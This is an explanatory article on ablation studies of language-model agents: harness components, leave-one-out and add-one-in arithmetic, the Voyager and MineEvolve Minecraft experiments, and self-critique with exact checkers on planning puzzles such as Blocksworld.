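# Ablating tools, memory and self-critique in language-model agents

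## What an agent is made of and what removing a part measures

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, running in a loop. The model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model or the program ends it. People use agents to fix software, handle customer-service requests, operate computers and analyse scientific data. Most agents have extra parts around the model, such as tools for searching and editing, notes kept from one task to the next, written plans, and steps in which the model checks its own work. Each part takes time and money, and there is an argument for why each should help. In an ablation, a researcher tests that argument by removing or replacing one part, running the agent on the same tasks, and measuring how the success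 rate changes.

### The loop and its parts

An agent is a model plus a harness, which some authors call a scaffold. The harness is everything in the agent except the model. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) settled on this definition in *Harness Engineering* after reading the source code of eleven coding agents. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) split the harness into six jobs: presenting observations, choosing what goes into the model's context (the text it can read at a given moment), running the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and verifying results.

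Suppose a shop's website accepts the coupon code SPRING10 but rejects spring10, and a developer gives the bug report to an agent. The model starts with the report, some instructions and a description of its tools. It writes a command that searches the code for the word "coupon". The harness runs the command and adds the output to the context. The output shows which file compares the codes, so the model opens that file, makes the comparison ignore capitalization, and runs the project's tests. One test fails because a second function also compares codes. The model fixes that function too and reruns the tests. They pass, and the model declares the job finished. The full record of actions and observations in such an attempt is called a trajectory.

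Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, write the loop in symbols. At step t the model has a history h_t, which contains the task and every earlier action and result, and a memory m_t, such as a summary or some retrieved notes. It draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on both:

a_t ~ π( · | h_t, m_t)

The action is either a tool call, whose result joins the history, or Finish(y), which ends the run with the answer y. Because each action is sampled, two runs of the same agent on the same bug can diverge at any step, and one may succeed where the other fails.

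An agent's tools determine which actions it can take. In the bash-only setting, the agent acts only by typing shell commands, with no special file or search tools. One such agent, mini-SWE-agent, is a loop around a single tool in about 100 lines of Python, whereas Anthropic's Claude Code has 43 tools. Barbaste and colleagues note that mini-SWE-agent's reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, are in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. This is a good reason to ask what the extra code contributes, but the scores aren't enough to answer that because they come from different models at different dates.

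A persistent store supplies part of m_t. It keeps notes, skills or records outside the model's context for use later in the same task or in later ones. If the store had held a note from last month that the checkout code compares coupons in two places, the agent would have avoided its failed test. Planning usually happens before the first action. The model writes out the steps it intends to take, and that text stays in the history and influences every later choice. Self-critique happens just before an action or just before Finish, when the harness prompts the model to judge its own plan, action or answer and perhaps revise it.

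### Checking with and without outside evidence

Self-critique is the model checking its own work, as when it rereads its coupon patch and concludes that the patch looks right. An external verifier draws on something besides the model's own judgement, such as a test suite run by the harness, a simulator or a program that enforces rules. Giving the same model a fresh prompt to act as a strict reviewer is still self-critique, and the reviewer may repeat the mistake of assuming that only one function compares codes.

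In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) regard this shared information as the central difficulty of verification. In the research they review, models that correct themselves without new information sometimes fail to improve and sometimes get worse, while methods that add feedback or independent questions do better.

Real trajectories suggest the same. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 agent runs in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. In software engineering, the agents overlooked that mistake in their reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because a failing test or an error message exposed the problem. Agents operating a computer through a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. The contrast suggests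 that outside feedback is valuable, but the two groups also differed in their tasks, models and harnesses, and an ablation would have to hold these fixed to isolate the effect of feedback.

Outside evidence also has to change what the agent does next. Wang and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents cooperate. In 72% of the runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. So if removing a verifier changes nothing, the verifier may have been uninformative, or the harness may never have used its output.

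### Scoring an agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a hidden scorer, or oracle, that checks whether the agent completed each one. For the coupon bug, the oracle could be a set of tests that the agent never sees. The success rate, S, is the share of attempts that pass this check. Changes in S are given in percentage points, so a rise from 60% to 66% is 6 points, although it is a 10% relative increase.

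The agent's own checks can give a different result from the oracle. Suppose the project's tests don't cover the second comparison function. The agent repairs the first, sees every test pass, and finishes. The system has accepted a wrong result as complete, which is a false pass. False passes are hard to spot from the outside. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues examined, the final step looked correct on its own. A check can therefore be useful without raising the success rate, if it turns false passes into visible failures that a person can follow up.

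Ablations work best as paired comparisons, in which both versions of the agent attempt the same tasks. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, both versions solve 55, neither solves 28, only the full agent solves 12, and only the reduced agent solves 5. The success rates are 67% and 60%. The 7-point difference comes entirely from the 17 tasks on which the versions disagree, which split 12 to 5. Seventeen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that lopsided about one time in seven, so the evidence that the part helps is weaker than it looks from the success rates alone. Some tasks would also have different outcomes if the researcher ran the same agent twice.

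An agent with an average success rate of 80% might solve the same 80% of tasks every time and always fail the rest, or it might have an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt. These cases can be distinguished with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. With k = 3, the first agent scores 80% and the second scores 0.8³, or about 51%.

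### Taking a part out and putting one in

The word "ablation" comes from brain research, where it means selectively removing or destroying tissue to learn what the tissue does. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) dates the practice back more than two hundred years. The French physiologist Pierre Flourens, for example, removed parts of animals' nervous systems and watched which abilities disappeared. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the term to computer systems in the 1970s, in a tutorial on programs that understand speech. He did so because engineers can design every part of a system and still not know what each part contributes, which remains true today. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025), which traces the term to Newell, criticizes deep learning researchers for often running ablations afterwards to justify a module they have just introduced,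 rather than to find out how the system works.

An ablation is informative only if the agent can still function without the part. A bash-only agent will predictably score zero without its shell. If an agent loses its file editor but still has a shell, it will probably edit files with shell commands instead. The experiment then measures the editor's advantage over the shell, not the value of being able to edit files. Sometimes it is better to replace the part than to remove it. A sham control matches the part's form or length but lacks its useful content. For example, a plan made of generic advice could replace a plan for the task. This tests whether the content helped or whether any extra text would have had the same effect.

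There are two simple ways to put a number on part i. The leave-one-out effect starts from the complete agent:

S(full) − S(full without i)

The add-one-in effect starts from a stripped-down one:

S(bare plus i) − S(bare)

Both measure how much part i contributes, but they can differ because the agent has different other parts in each case. The invented success rates below show two ways this can happen. In the middle column, A is a test runner and B is self-critique, and they catch many of the same bugs. In the right-hand column, A is a store of notes and B is the only tool that can search it.

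| Agent | Parts that overlap | Parts that need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 50% | 50% |
| Bare plus A | 65% | 50% |
| Bare plus B | 62% | 50% |
| Full (A and B) | 67% | 60% |

Adding the test runner to the bare agent gains 15 points, but removing it from the full agent loses only 5. For self-critique the figures are 12 and 2. A team that looked only at leave-one-out effects might judge both checks nearly worthless, delete both, and lose 17 points. With the notes and the search tool the error runs the other way: each adds nothing alone, and removing either costs the full 10. For a system of two parts the gap between the measures is the same whichever part one asks about:

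leave-one-out − add-one-in = S(full) − S(bare plus A) − S(bare plus B) + S(bare)

This quantity, the interaction, is −10 points for the overlapping pair and +10 for the pair that depend on each other. With more parts there are more possible starting points, so the Shapley value averages a part's marginal contribution over every order in which the parts could be added.

Overlap of this kind occurs in real systems. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then switched off its units one at a time and in pairs. Removing a pair did more harm than the two single removals added together, which suggests that the units' functions overlapped. They also found a unit whose removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but improved recognition of the digit 5. Similarly, an agent's tools or notes can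 help on average but do harm on some kinds of task.

### Why task length changes the answer

Suppose a task takes N steps, all of which must succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of completing the task is then p^N. If some part, perhaps a better file viewer, raises p from 0.98 to 0.99, its measured effect depends heavily on the length of the tasks in the benchmark.

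| Steps | Success with the part (p = 0.99) | Success without it (p = 0.98) | Leave-one-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 90.4% | 4.7 points |
| 50 | 60.5% | 36.4% | 24.1 points |
| 500 | 0.7% | under 0.01% | 0.7 points |

The file viewer is the same in every row. On short tasks both agents nearly always succeed, and on very long ones both nearly always fail. The gap between their success rates peaks at about 25 percentage points, near 69 steps, and then shrinks. At 500 steps the agent with the file viewer is still about 160 times as likely to succeed, but it would average less than one success on a benchmark of 100 such tasks. A finding of "no effect" on tasks like these would be almost no evidence about whether the file viewer helps.

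*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can be before the success rate drops to a chosen level s, which is ln(s) / ln(p) steps. With s at one half, an agent with p = 0.98 manages about 34 steps and one with p = 0.99 about 69. Halving the per-step error rate roughly doubles the task length an agent can manage, so a small improvement on a single step can matter a great deal over a long task.

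### Where the arithmetic breaks down

Sinha and colleagues state the two assumptions behind this formula: the chance of a correct step is constant and independent of earlier steps, and the agent never corrects a mistake. They tested the first assumption by giving models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, naming a word at each turn, and asking for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but in one test even the best model, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns.

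To find out why, the researchers inserted errors at a chosen rate into the record of the models' earlier answers. The more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering stayed steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Deleting the earlier history reduced the problem for models that answered directly. A harness that preserves the whole history could therefore harm one model and have no effect on another, so ablation results may not carry over between models.

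Agents' errors cluster strongly as they work. Rahman and colleagues found that in software engineering, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering probably reflects task difficulty, since agents make more errors throughout hard tasks. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about observational results in general and give more causal weight to experiments that inject errors, such as the one by Sinha and colleagues.

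For the same overall error rate, clustering can leave more long runs free of mistakes than p^N implies, because the errors pile up in fewer runs. If the two software-engineering rates held throughout a run, about 4.8% of all steps would be wrong. If those errors were independent, 9% of 50-step runs would have no mistakes, compared with 21% when they cluster. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than an established law, and suggests that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly.

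Recovery matters even more for judging self-critique and verifiers, since under p^N every mistake is fatal. The coupon agent mistakenly repaired only one function, but recovered after a test failed. Wang and colleagues sketch a model that includes recovery. A run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing irreversibly and a chance r of becoming clean again. Over 100 steps, about 10% of runs avoid irreversible failure when r is zero, and about 60% do when r is 0.25. The numbers are illustrative, but they show how a check could raise this share by about 50 percentage points on long tasks without preventing any first mistakes.

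Comparing results across task lengths can also mislead. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent's risk of failure is constant for each minute a human would need for the task, which would give every agent a half-life. By 2026 Ord had concluded that the risk instead declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that data pooled from different tasks cannot show this. If half of all tasks carry a 0.1% risk of failure per step and the other half 5%, the average risk among surviving runs starts at about 2.6% per step and falls to about 0.5% after 50 steps. The average falls because most attempts at the harder tasks have already failed, even though the risk within each run stays the same. An ablation that compares short tasks with long ones can likewise attribute to length an effect that comes from the kind of task. Repeated runs of the same tasks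 help to separate the two.

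## Voyager in Minecraft: removing the skill library and the self-check

Minecraft is a video game with no set goal. Players dig up materials and craft them into tools, which let them mine better materials. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone one can mine iron, and an iron one can mine diamond. Getting most items therefore requires a series of earlier steps, which makes the game useful for studying agents on long tasks. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 control a Minecraft character, then removed or replaced parts of the system one at a time. GPT-4 is long out of date, but later agent papers often present ablations the same way, with one score for the full system and one for each version that lacks a part.

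### How Voyager works

In Voyager, GPT-4 controls the character by writing JavaScript programs from ready-made commands for moving, mining and crafting. It reads a text description of the character's inventory, health and surroundings, and doesn't see the screen. Three parts of the harness organise this work.

The automatic curriculum picks the next task by prompting GPT-4 with the overall goal (to discover as many different things as possible), the character's current state, and the tasks it has completed and failed so far. Suppose GPT-4 proposes crafting a stone shovel.

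The skill library is a persistent store of programs that worked. The harness compares the new task with the descriptions of the stored programs and copies the five closest matches into the prompt. GPT-4 can build on them. For example, its program for making a shovel might call an older one that collects cobblestone. The harness runs the new program and sends GPT-4 any programming errors and messages from the game, such as a note that the shovel needs two more sticks.

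In the self-verification step, a separate GPT-4 call is given the task and the character's state after the program has run, and judges whether the task is done. If the check passes, the harness adds the program to the library and requests a new task from the curriculum. If it fails, the call also suggests a fix and GPT-4 revises the program, but after four unsuccessful rounds the harness moves on to another task. This check falls between self-critique and an external verifier, because a model makes the judgement but has access to the inventory supplied by the game.

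### What happened without each part

The researchers counted the distinct items the character obtained in 160 iterations, each one round of writing code. The full system averaged 63 items over three runs. The researchers reported the main ablations as relative changes, which the last column converts into approximate item counts.

| Change to Voyager | Reported result | Items found |
|---|---|---|
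| None | – | 63 |
| Random tasks replace the curriculum | 93% fewer items | about 4 |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code | full system finds 5.7 times as many | about 11 |
| No self-verification | 73% fewer items | about 17 |
| No skill library | progress levels off late in the run | no figure given |

Three runs is a small sample, but the full system found 58, 63 and 67 items, so a loss of 46 or more is unlikely to be due to chance. The losses are harder to interpret because the number of items found is not a success rate. A flower counts as much as a diamond, and the agent chooses its own tasks, so the different versions weren't attempting the same ones.

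The random curriculum is a particularly harsh replacement. It drew tasks from a list of 101 items that Voyager had obtained, so a diamond sword could come up before the character owned any wood. The 93% drop shows that task order matters a lot, but not that GPT-4 has to choose it. Wang and colleagues also tried a hand-written curriculum, which did worse than the automatic one. But it listed ten steps leading to a single diamond, while the score rewarded variety. A hand-written list that aimed for variety would have been a fairer comparison.

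### The self-check did more than catch mistakes

The 73% drop is the result most relevant to self-critique, but it reflects more than the loss of error-catching. Removing self-verification also disrupted how Voyager determined when the agent moved on, which programs entered the library, and which tasks the curriculum treated as completed.

The change in pace alone could account for much of the drop. Without self-verification, the harness gave every task four rounds of code, however easy it was, so 160 iterations covered only 40 tasks. If each task yielded one new item, a character that never failed would finish with 40 items. The pace would then explain 23 of the 46 missing items, before counting any undetected mistakes. The real share could be higher or lower, since one task can yield several items and the full system also spends several rounds on some tasks.

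The results for AutoGPT, an open-source agent that Wang and colleagues adapted for comparison, are another reason for caution. AutoGPT had no self-verification, skill library or automatic curriculum, and it treated a subgoal as finished once the code ran without an error. It averaged about 19 items, slightly more than Voyager did with only self-verification removed. The two agents differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the stopping rule, but the Voyager ablation could have used the same rule. A sham control would have gone further by moving on after the same number of rounds as the full system while withholding the check's verdicts and advice.

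The self-check also made mistakes, such as sometimes failing to recognise that a character holding spider string had beaten a spider. These errors waste rounds, but they don't inflate the score, because the researchers counted items the character actually had.

### The library saved time more clearly than it raised success

Wang and colleagues gave no percentage for removing the skill library, but they ran two further tests with and without it. The first measured how quickly the agent progressed to better tools. With the library, it needed an average of 11 iterations to reach stone tools and 21 to reach iron. Without it, the agent needed 9 and 29. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Only one of the six runs, one with the library, reached a diamond tool.

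In the second test, the researchers emptied the character's inventory, put it in a new world and gave it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Each version had three attempts at each task, with at most 50 iterations per attempt.

| Agent | Without the library | With Voyager's library |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 11 of 12 attempts succeeded | 12 of 12 |
| AutoGPT | 0 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

Voyager's success rate was already almost as high as it could be without the skill library, but adding the library cut its average across the four tasks from about 30 iterations to 19. AutoGPT had much more room to improve, and with the library it solved some tasks for the first time. This add-one-in test is better evidence that the stored programs were useful than the main ablation, which gives no percentage for the effect of removing the library.

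However, the comparison counts only the iterations spent after the library was built. If the library came from one 160-iteration run, saving 11 iterations per task would offset that run only after about 15 tasks. The library could still be worth building, since the first run also found items.

### Do agents reuse what they store?

A stored program can help only if the agent uses it. Voyager's search retrieved the relevant skill among its five results 96.5% of the time, but GPT-4 could have read those five programs and still written its own from scratch. A count of how often new programs called old ones would be direct evidence of use.

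Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, made this kind of count for two systems that solve mathematics problems. LEGO-Prover learned more than 20,000 lemmas, which are small proved results stored for use in later proofs. In the released logs of its successful final attempts, 1,233 lemmas appeared in the model's prompts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE stores Python functions, and across 3,201 test questions, correct answers reused its learned functions only three times.

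In their original papers, both systems were nonetheless more accurate with a library than without one. To find out why, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues blocked reuse and changed as little else as possible. They gave LEGO-Prover a separate library for every problem, so that it could still retry failed lemmas but couldn't carry them over to other problems. On 12 problems, it solved one fewer than the normal version. For TroVE, they stopped the model from importing stored functions but kept its 15 attempts per question and its majority vote. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects tested, and in number theory it went from 25.8% to 29.0%. The researchers concluded that retrying and voting had produced most of the gains credited to the libraries, and that the original ablations had removed too much at once. Voyager's self-verification ablation also removed too much at once.

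This doesn't show that Voyager ignored its library. A shared library has little chance to prove useful on twelve problems, and Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE have little in common beyond what standard Python packages already cover. Minecraft tasks overlap much more, since many tools need sticks and a crafting table. Voyager also ran its programs in the game before storing them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, contrasts this with the SkillsBench benchmark, where skills that models wrote for themselves lowered success by an average of 1.3 points. In *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), a longer study of LEGO-Prover, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues asked future researchers to observe directly how agents use their libraries and to include baselines with the same computing budget.

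### MineEvolve separates skills from remedies

A more recent Minecraft agent partly meets the second request. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Steve-Evolving*, and a later version of their work calls it MineEvolve. A language model plans a series of subgoals, and a separate game-playing model, STEVE-1, carries them out. After each subgoal, the harness records whether it succeeded, what changed in the inventory and, if it failed, which of 11 types of failure occurred. The harness turns successes into skills and repeated failures into remedies. For example, if crafting fails because there is no crafting table, the remedy is for the planner to place one before trying again.

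The March 2026 ablation used 42 hard tasks involving iron, diamond, armour and redstone, the game's wiring material. Its score is the success rate on these fixed tasks, whereas Voyager's is a count of items. Xie and colleagues reported results separately for each task group, and the averages below weight each group by its number of tasks.

| What the planner could use | Success on hard tasks |
|---|---|
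| Skills and remedies | 36.8% |
| Remedies, no skills | 34.0% |
| Skills, no remedies | 27.7% |
| Neither | 13.6% |

Removing skills lowers the score by 2.8 points, and removing remedies lowers it by 9.1. The full system scored 37.1% in a separate set of runs, which differs from its original score by much less than 2.8 points, though this is the only rerun comparison available. The agent without skills could still consult raw records of past attempts, which may be why its score fell so little.

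The measured effect of skills or remedies depends as much on the baseline as on which of the two is tested. Measured from the 13.6% in the bottom row, skills alone add 14.1 points and remedies alone add 20.4. These gains are much larger than the drops from removing either one, so the two seem to overlap, each able to make up for much of the other's absence. The 13.6%, however, comes from an agent that built up its store but couldn't show it to the planner. In the later version, an agent with an empty store scored 25.1%. From that baseline, skills alone would add 2.6 points and remedies alone 8.9, almost exactly the drops from removing them, and the overlap would disappear. This comparison is only rough, because the two baseline scores come from different experiments.

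The later version also compares ways of learning from experience, holding constant the STEVE-1 controller, the amount of retrieved text and the budget of model calls during evaluation. All the agents began with a 25.1% success rate on the hard tasks. After 400 episodes of experience, an agent with a static store reached 28.2%, one that wrote free-form reflections reached 29.6%, and the full system, which keeps checking and merging its entries, reached 35.0%. In a separate comparison of feedback, success was 37.1% with the detailed failure records, 30.0% with free-form reflection and 27.1% when the agent learned only whether it had succeeded.

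Extra calls during the test can't explain much of the improvement. The full system averaged 7.8 calls per episode with an empty store and 8.3 after 400 episodes, an increase of about 6%. Extra text is unlikely to explain its lead over reflection, since reflection also gives the planner text about past attempts. But the fixed budget covers only evaluation. As with Voyager, a full accounting would include the earlier work of building and maintaining the store.

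Xie and colleagues also found that knowledge from easier tasks could carry over to diamond tasks. An agent with an empty store succeeded on diamond tasks 2.9% of the time. The success rate was 13.9% for an agent that learned only from diamond tasks, and 16.4% for an agent with a frozen store built entirely on easier tasks. An agent that kept learning from both kinds of task reached 17.6%.

Two of the same researchers later helped run a stricter test of transfer, with less encouraging results. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's stored experience helped it after a reset. The researchers let the agent gather experience, then reset the world and the inventory and kept only what the agent had stored. They compared related experience with no experience, unrelated experience, and related tasks in shuffled order. The last two are sham controls, because the agent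 takes the same number of steps in the game but lacks either the relevant lessons or a sensible order.

When the target was a stone tool, agents completed 15% of the stages with no earlier experience, 5% with related experience, 2.5% with unrelated experience and 7.5% with the shuffled version. Related experience had no reliable advantage over the two controls in any of the three families of tasks, but each comparison used only five seeds. The agent also struggled while gathering experience, completing just 15% of the stages in the related tasks for stone tools. It may have had few successes worth storing, so the result is weak evidence against libraries built by agents that can already do the basic tasks.

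## Self-critique in planning puzzles

Voyager's self-check used the game's record of the inventory, so removing the check took away outside evidence as well as the model's review of its own work. With planning puzzles, researchers can test this review without outside evidence. The model judges its plan from the text of the puzzle, and a separate program then determines whether the judgement was right.

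One such puzzle is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, stack one on another, or unstack it. It can lift a block only if the hand is empty and nothing sits on top of the block. Suppose a red block is on a blue one, and the goal is to have blue on red. A correct plan has four actions:

1. Unstack red from blue.
2. Put red on the table.
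3. Pick up blue.
4. Stack blue on red.

Without the second action, the plan fails at "pick up blue", because the hand is still holding red. A checking program finds such errors by going through the plan one action at a time, testing each action against the rules and updating the blocks' positions. It needs no answer key, and it accepts any plan that reaches the goal.

In a self-critique loop, the model writes a plan and then, in response to a second prompt, judges whether the plan is correct. If the model approves the plan, the harness returns it. Otherwise, the harness adds the plan and the critique to the prompt and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. Researchers call this intrinsic self-critique, or intrinsic self-correction, because the judgement uses nothing from outside the model.

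### Replacing the critic with an exact checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran this loop with GPT-4 for up to 15 rounds on 100 examples of each of four puzzles: Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, graph colouring and the Game of 24. Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with misleading names, such as "succumb" for putting down a block. In graph colouring, the model colours points so that no two connected points match. In the Game of 24, it combines four numbers to make 24.

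The researchers then replaced the critic with an exact checker and varied how much feedback it gave the model. In the version with the least feedback, they repeated the original prompt, with no record of the model's earlier failures, until the checker approved an answer.

| Setup | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Graph colouring | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 40% | 4% | 16% | 5% |
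| GPT-4 as critic | 55% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
| Checker gives only a verdict | 60% | 10% | 38% | 36% |
| Checker names the first error | 87% | 8% | 37% | 38% |
| Checker lists every error | 83% | 6% | 34% | – |
| Checker, up to 15 fresh attempts | 68% | 9% | 40% | 28% |
| Most common of 15 answers, no checker | 42% | 4% | 14% | 6% |

In three of the puzzles, the verdict mattered, but also naming the first error changed the score by no more than 2 points. Fresh attempts with no feedback did about as well in two of the three. In Blocksworld, however, naming the first error added 27 points over the bare verdict, far too large a gain to attribute to chance. Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a reliable checker, but their Blocksworld result shows that an explanation can matter a great deal. The same kind of explanation didn't help in Mystery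 Blocksworld, perhaps because GPT-4 could barely plan there.

GPT-4's self-critique helped in Blocksworld but seriously hurt performance in graph colouring, because the critic rejected good answers. When the researchers tested the critic separately, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. A loop with such a critic discards correct answers and runs out of rounds on later, worse ones.

### When revision helps and when it does damage

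A critic's hit rate, h, is the share of wrong plans it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct plans it flags. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 flagged 281 of 345 wrong plans and 24 of 155 correct ones, so h was 81% and f was 15%.

The effect on success also depends on what happens after a flag. Let r be the share of flagged wrong plans that revision fixes, and b the share of flagged correct plans that it breaks. If a share p of first plans are correct, one round of revision changes the success rate by

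(1 − p) × h × r − p × f × b

The table below uses GPT-4's measured rates for h and f, with invented values of 40% for r and 60% for b. It shows what happens to 100 puzzles with a weak planner and with a strong one.

| | Weak planner | Strong planner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first plans | 40 | 90 |
| Wrong plans flagged | 49 of 60 | 8 of 10 |
| Wrong plans fixed | 20 | 3 |
| Correct plans flagged | 6 of 40 | 14 of 90 |
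| Correct plans broken | 4 | 8 |
| Correct plans after revision | 56 | 85 |

The same critic raises the weak planner's score by 16 points but lowers the strong planner's by 5, because most of the strong planner's first plans are already correct and revision can spoil them. With these values, revision stops helping once about 78% of first plans are correct. Upgrading the planner without improving the critic can therefore make a useful critic harmful.

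A model's self-critique can catch most wrong answers and still be of little use. In graph colouring, GPT-4 flagged 93% of wrong answers but also 96% of correct ones, so its objections were almost no help in deciding which answers to change.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) does the same calculation with two combined rates: the share of wrong answers that a revision corrects (h × r here) and the share of correct answers it corrupts (f × b). To break even, the correction rate must be 3 times the corruption rate when 75% of first answers are correct, and 19 times when 95% are correct.

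The effect of revision on real models' accuracy depends on how often their first answers are right. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open-weight models revise their answers on three benchmarks. On school maths problems, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19% of its correct ones wrong. On yes-or-no reading questions, the 70-billion-parameter version also corrected 35% but made only 5% wrong. Yet the small model's accuracy rose by 25.5 points and the large one's fell by 1.1, because their first answers had been right 17% and 89% of the time, respectively. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and benchmark.

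### Correct answers in the stopping rule

Some early experiments on self-correction hid this damage by using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the same kind of loop with and without access to the correct answers. On 200 maths word problems, GPT-4 got 95.5% right at the first attempt. When the harness stopped the loop as soon as an answer matched the answer key, accuracy rose to 97.5%. When GPT-4 reviewed its answers without the key, accuracy fell to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two.

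The answer key never appeared in the prompt, but the harness used it to decide when to stop revising. This was equivalent to having a critic that never made mistakes, so revision couldn't spoil a correct answer and every wrong one got another try. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) points out that a model told its answer to a four-option question is wrong can be right a third of the time just by picking at random from the other three. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the answer key, but fell to 38.1% after one round of revision without it.

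An exact checker for Blocksworld also never rejects a correct plan, but it works from the puzzle's rules, so an agent could use it on a new puzzle that nobody has solved. No such program exists for most word problems.

Reflexion, an influential agent design, relied on correct answers in one part of its evaluation. After a failed attempt, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the harness stores it for the next attempt. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, tested it on three kinds of task, with a different test for failure in each:

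- On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the harness compared the answer with the correct one.
- On household tasks in a text-based simulator, it used either the model's judgement or a simple rule, such as too many actions or the same action repeated without effect.
- On programming problems, it ran tests that the model had written.

So the leak affects only the HotpotQA result, which is still some evidence that reflection helps. The agents without reflection also retried the questions they had got wrong, and they solved none of them. Agents with reflection scored 8 points higher than agents that saw only their previous attempt. But an agent without an answer key couldn't be expected to reach the same accuracy.

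Shinn and colleagues also tested reflection and self-written tests separately and together, using GPT-4 on 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust.

| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 60% | 52% |
| With tests | 60% | 68% |

Reflection lowered success by 8 points without the tests and raised it by 8 with them, an interaction of +16 points. Each 8-point difference is only four problems, so this is weak evidence. Still, it's plausible that, as the researchers explain, the agent couldn't tell without tests when a program was already right, and it kept making harmful edits.

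### Checking a plan one action at a time

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind got much better results from self-critique in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). They mainly used Gemini 1.5 Pro, usually included 16 solved puzzles in the planning prompt, and allowed up to ten rounds of critique and revision. An exact checker scored the last plan but gave no feedback during these rounds. For comparison, the researchers also ran the loop with the checker as the critic.

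| Puzzle | First plan | After self-critique | Exact checker as critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 49.8% | 85.5% | 91.5% |
| Blocksworld, 3 to 7 blocks | 57.2% | 79.5% | 92.7% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 35.2% | 37.3% |
| Logistics (deliveries by truck and plane) | 60.7% | 93.2% | 95.0% |
| Mini-Grid (rooms, keys and a robot) | 57.7% | 75.2% | 79.8% |

These benchmarks have 600 or 1,000 puzzles each, so the gains are far too large to be due to chance. On the smaller Blocksworld puzzles, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rose from 68.0% to 89.5% and GPT-4o from 42.8% to 64.2%. Gemma 2 27B, a much smaller model, didn't improve. On a harder version of Mini-Grid, Gemini rose only from 39.7% to 43.5%, which could be due to chance.

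The critic's most common error was approving a wrong plan (a false pass). Voting reduced these errors. When the harness collected five independent critiques and followed the majority, success on the smaller Blocksworld puzzles rose from 85.5% to 89.3%. On the larger puzzles, success was 79.7% with one critique, 84.5% with two and 84.6% with five. A tie counted as a rejection, so with two critiques, both had to approve the plan.

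The most informative part of the study ablates the critic's prompt. The full prompt gave the rules of the puzzle and three steps for checking each action: look up what the action requires, check that those conditions hold, and write out the resulting state. It also told the model not to skip any action. The researchers removed these elements cumulatively, testing on 1,000 Blocksworld puzzles. About 56% of the first plans for these puzzles were correct.

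| Critic's prompt | Final success | Model calls per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 79.5% | 6.1 |
| Without the rules | 74.4% | 5.8 |
| Also without the three-step instruction | 64.0% | 4.1 |
| Also without "verify each action" | 57.5% | 3.4 |

The last version still asked the model to reason through the plan and judge it, but barely improved on the first attempt. Someone who tried only that prompt would have concluded that Gemini can't critique its own plans. Writing out the state helps because many errors are visible only in context. For example, "pick up blue" is a valid action unless the hand is already holding red.

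### Explaining the disagreement

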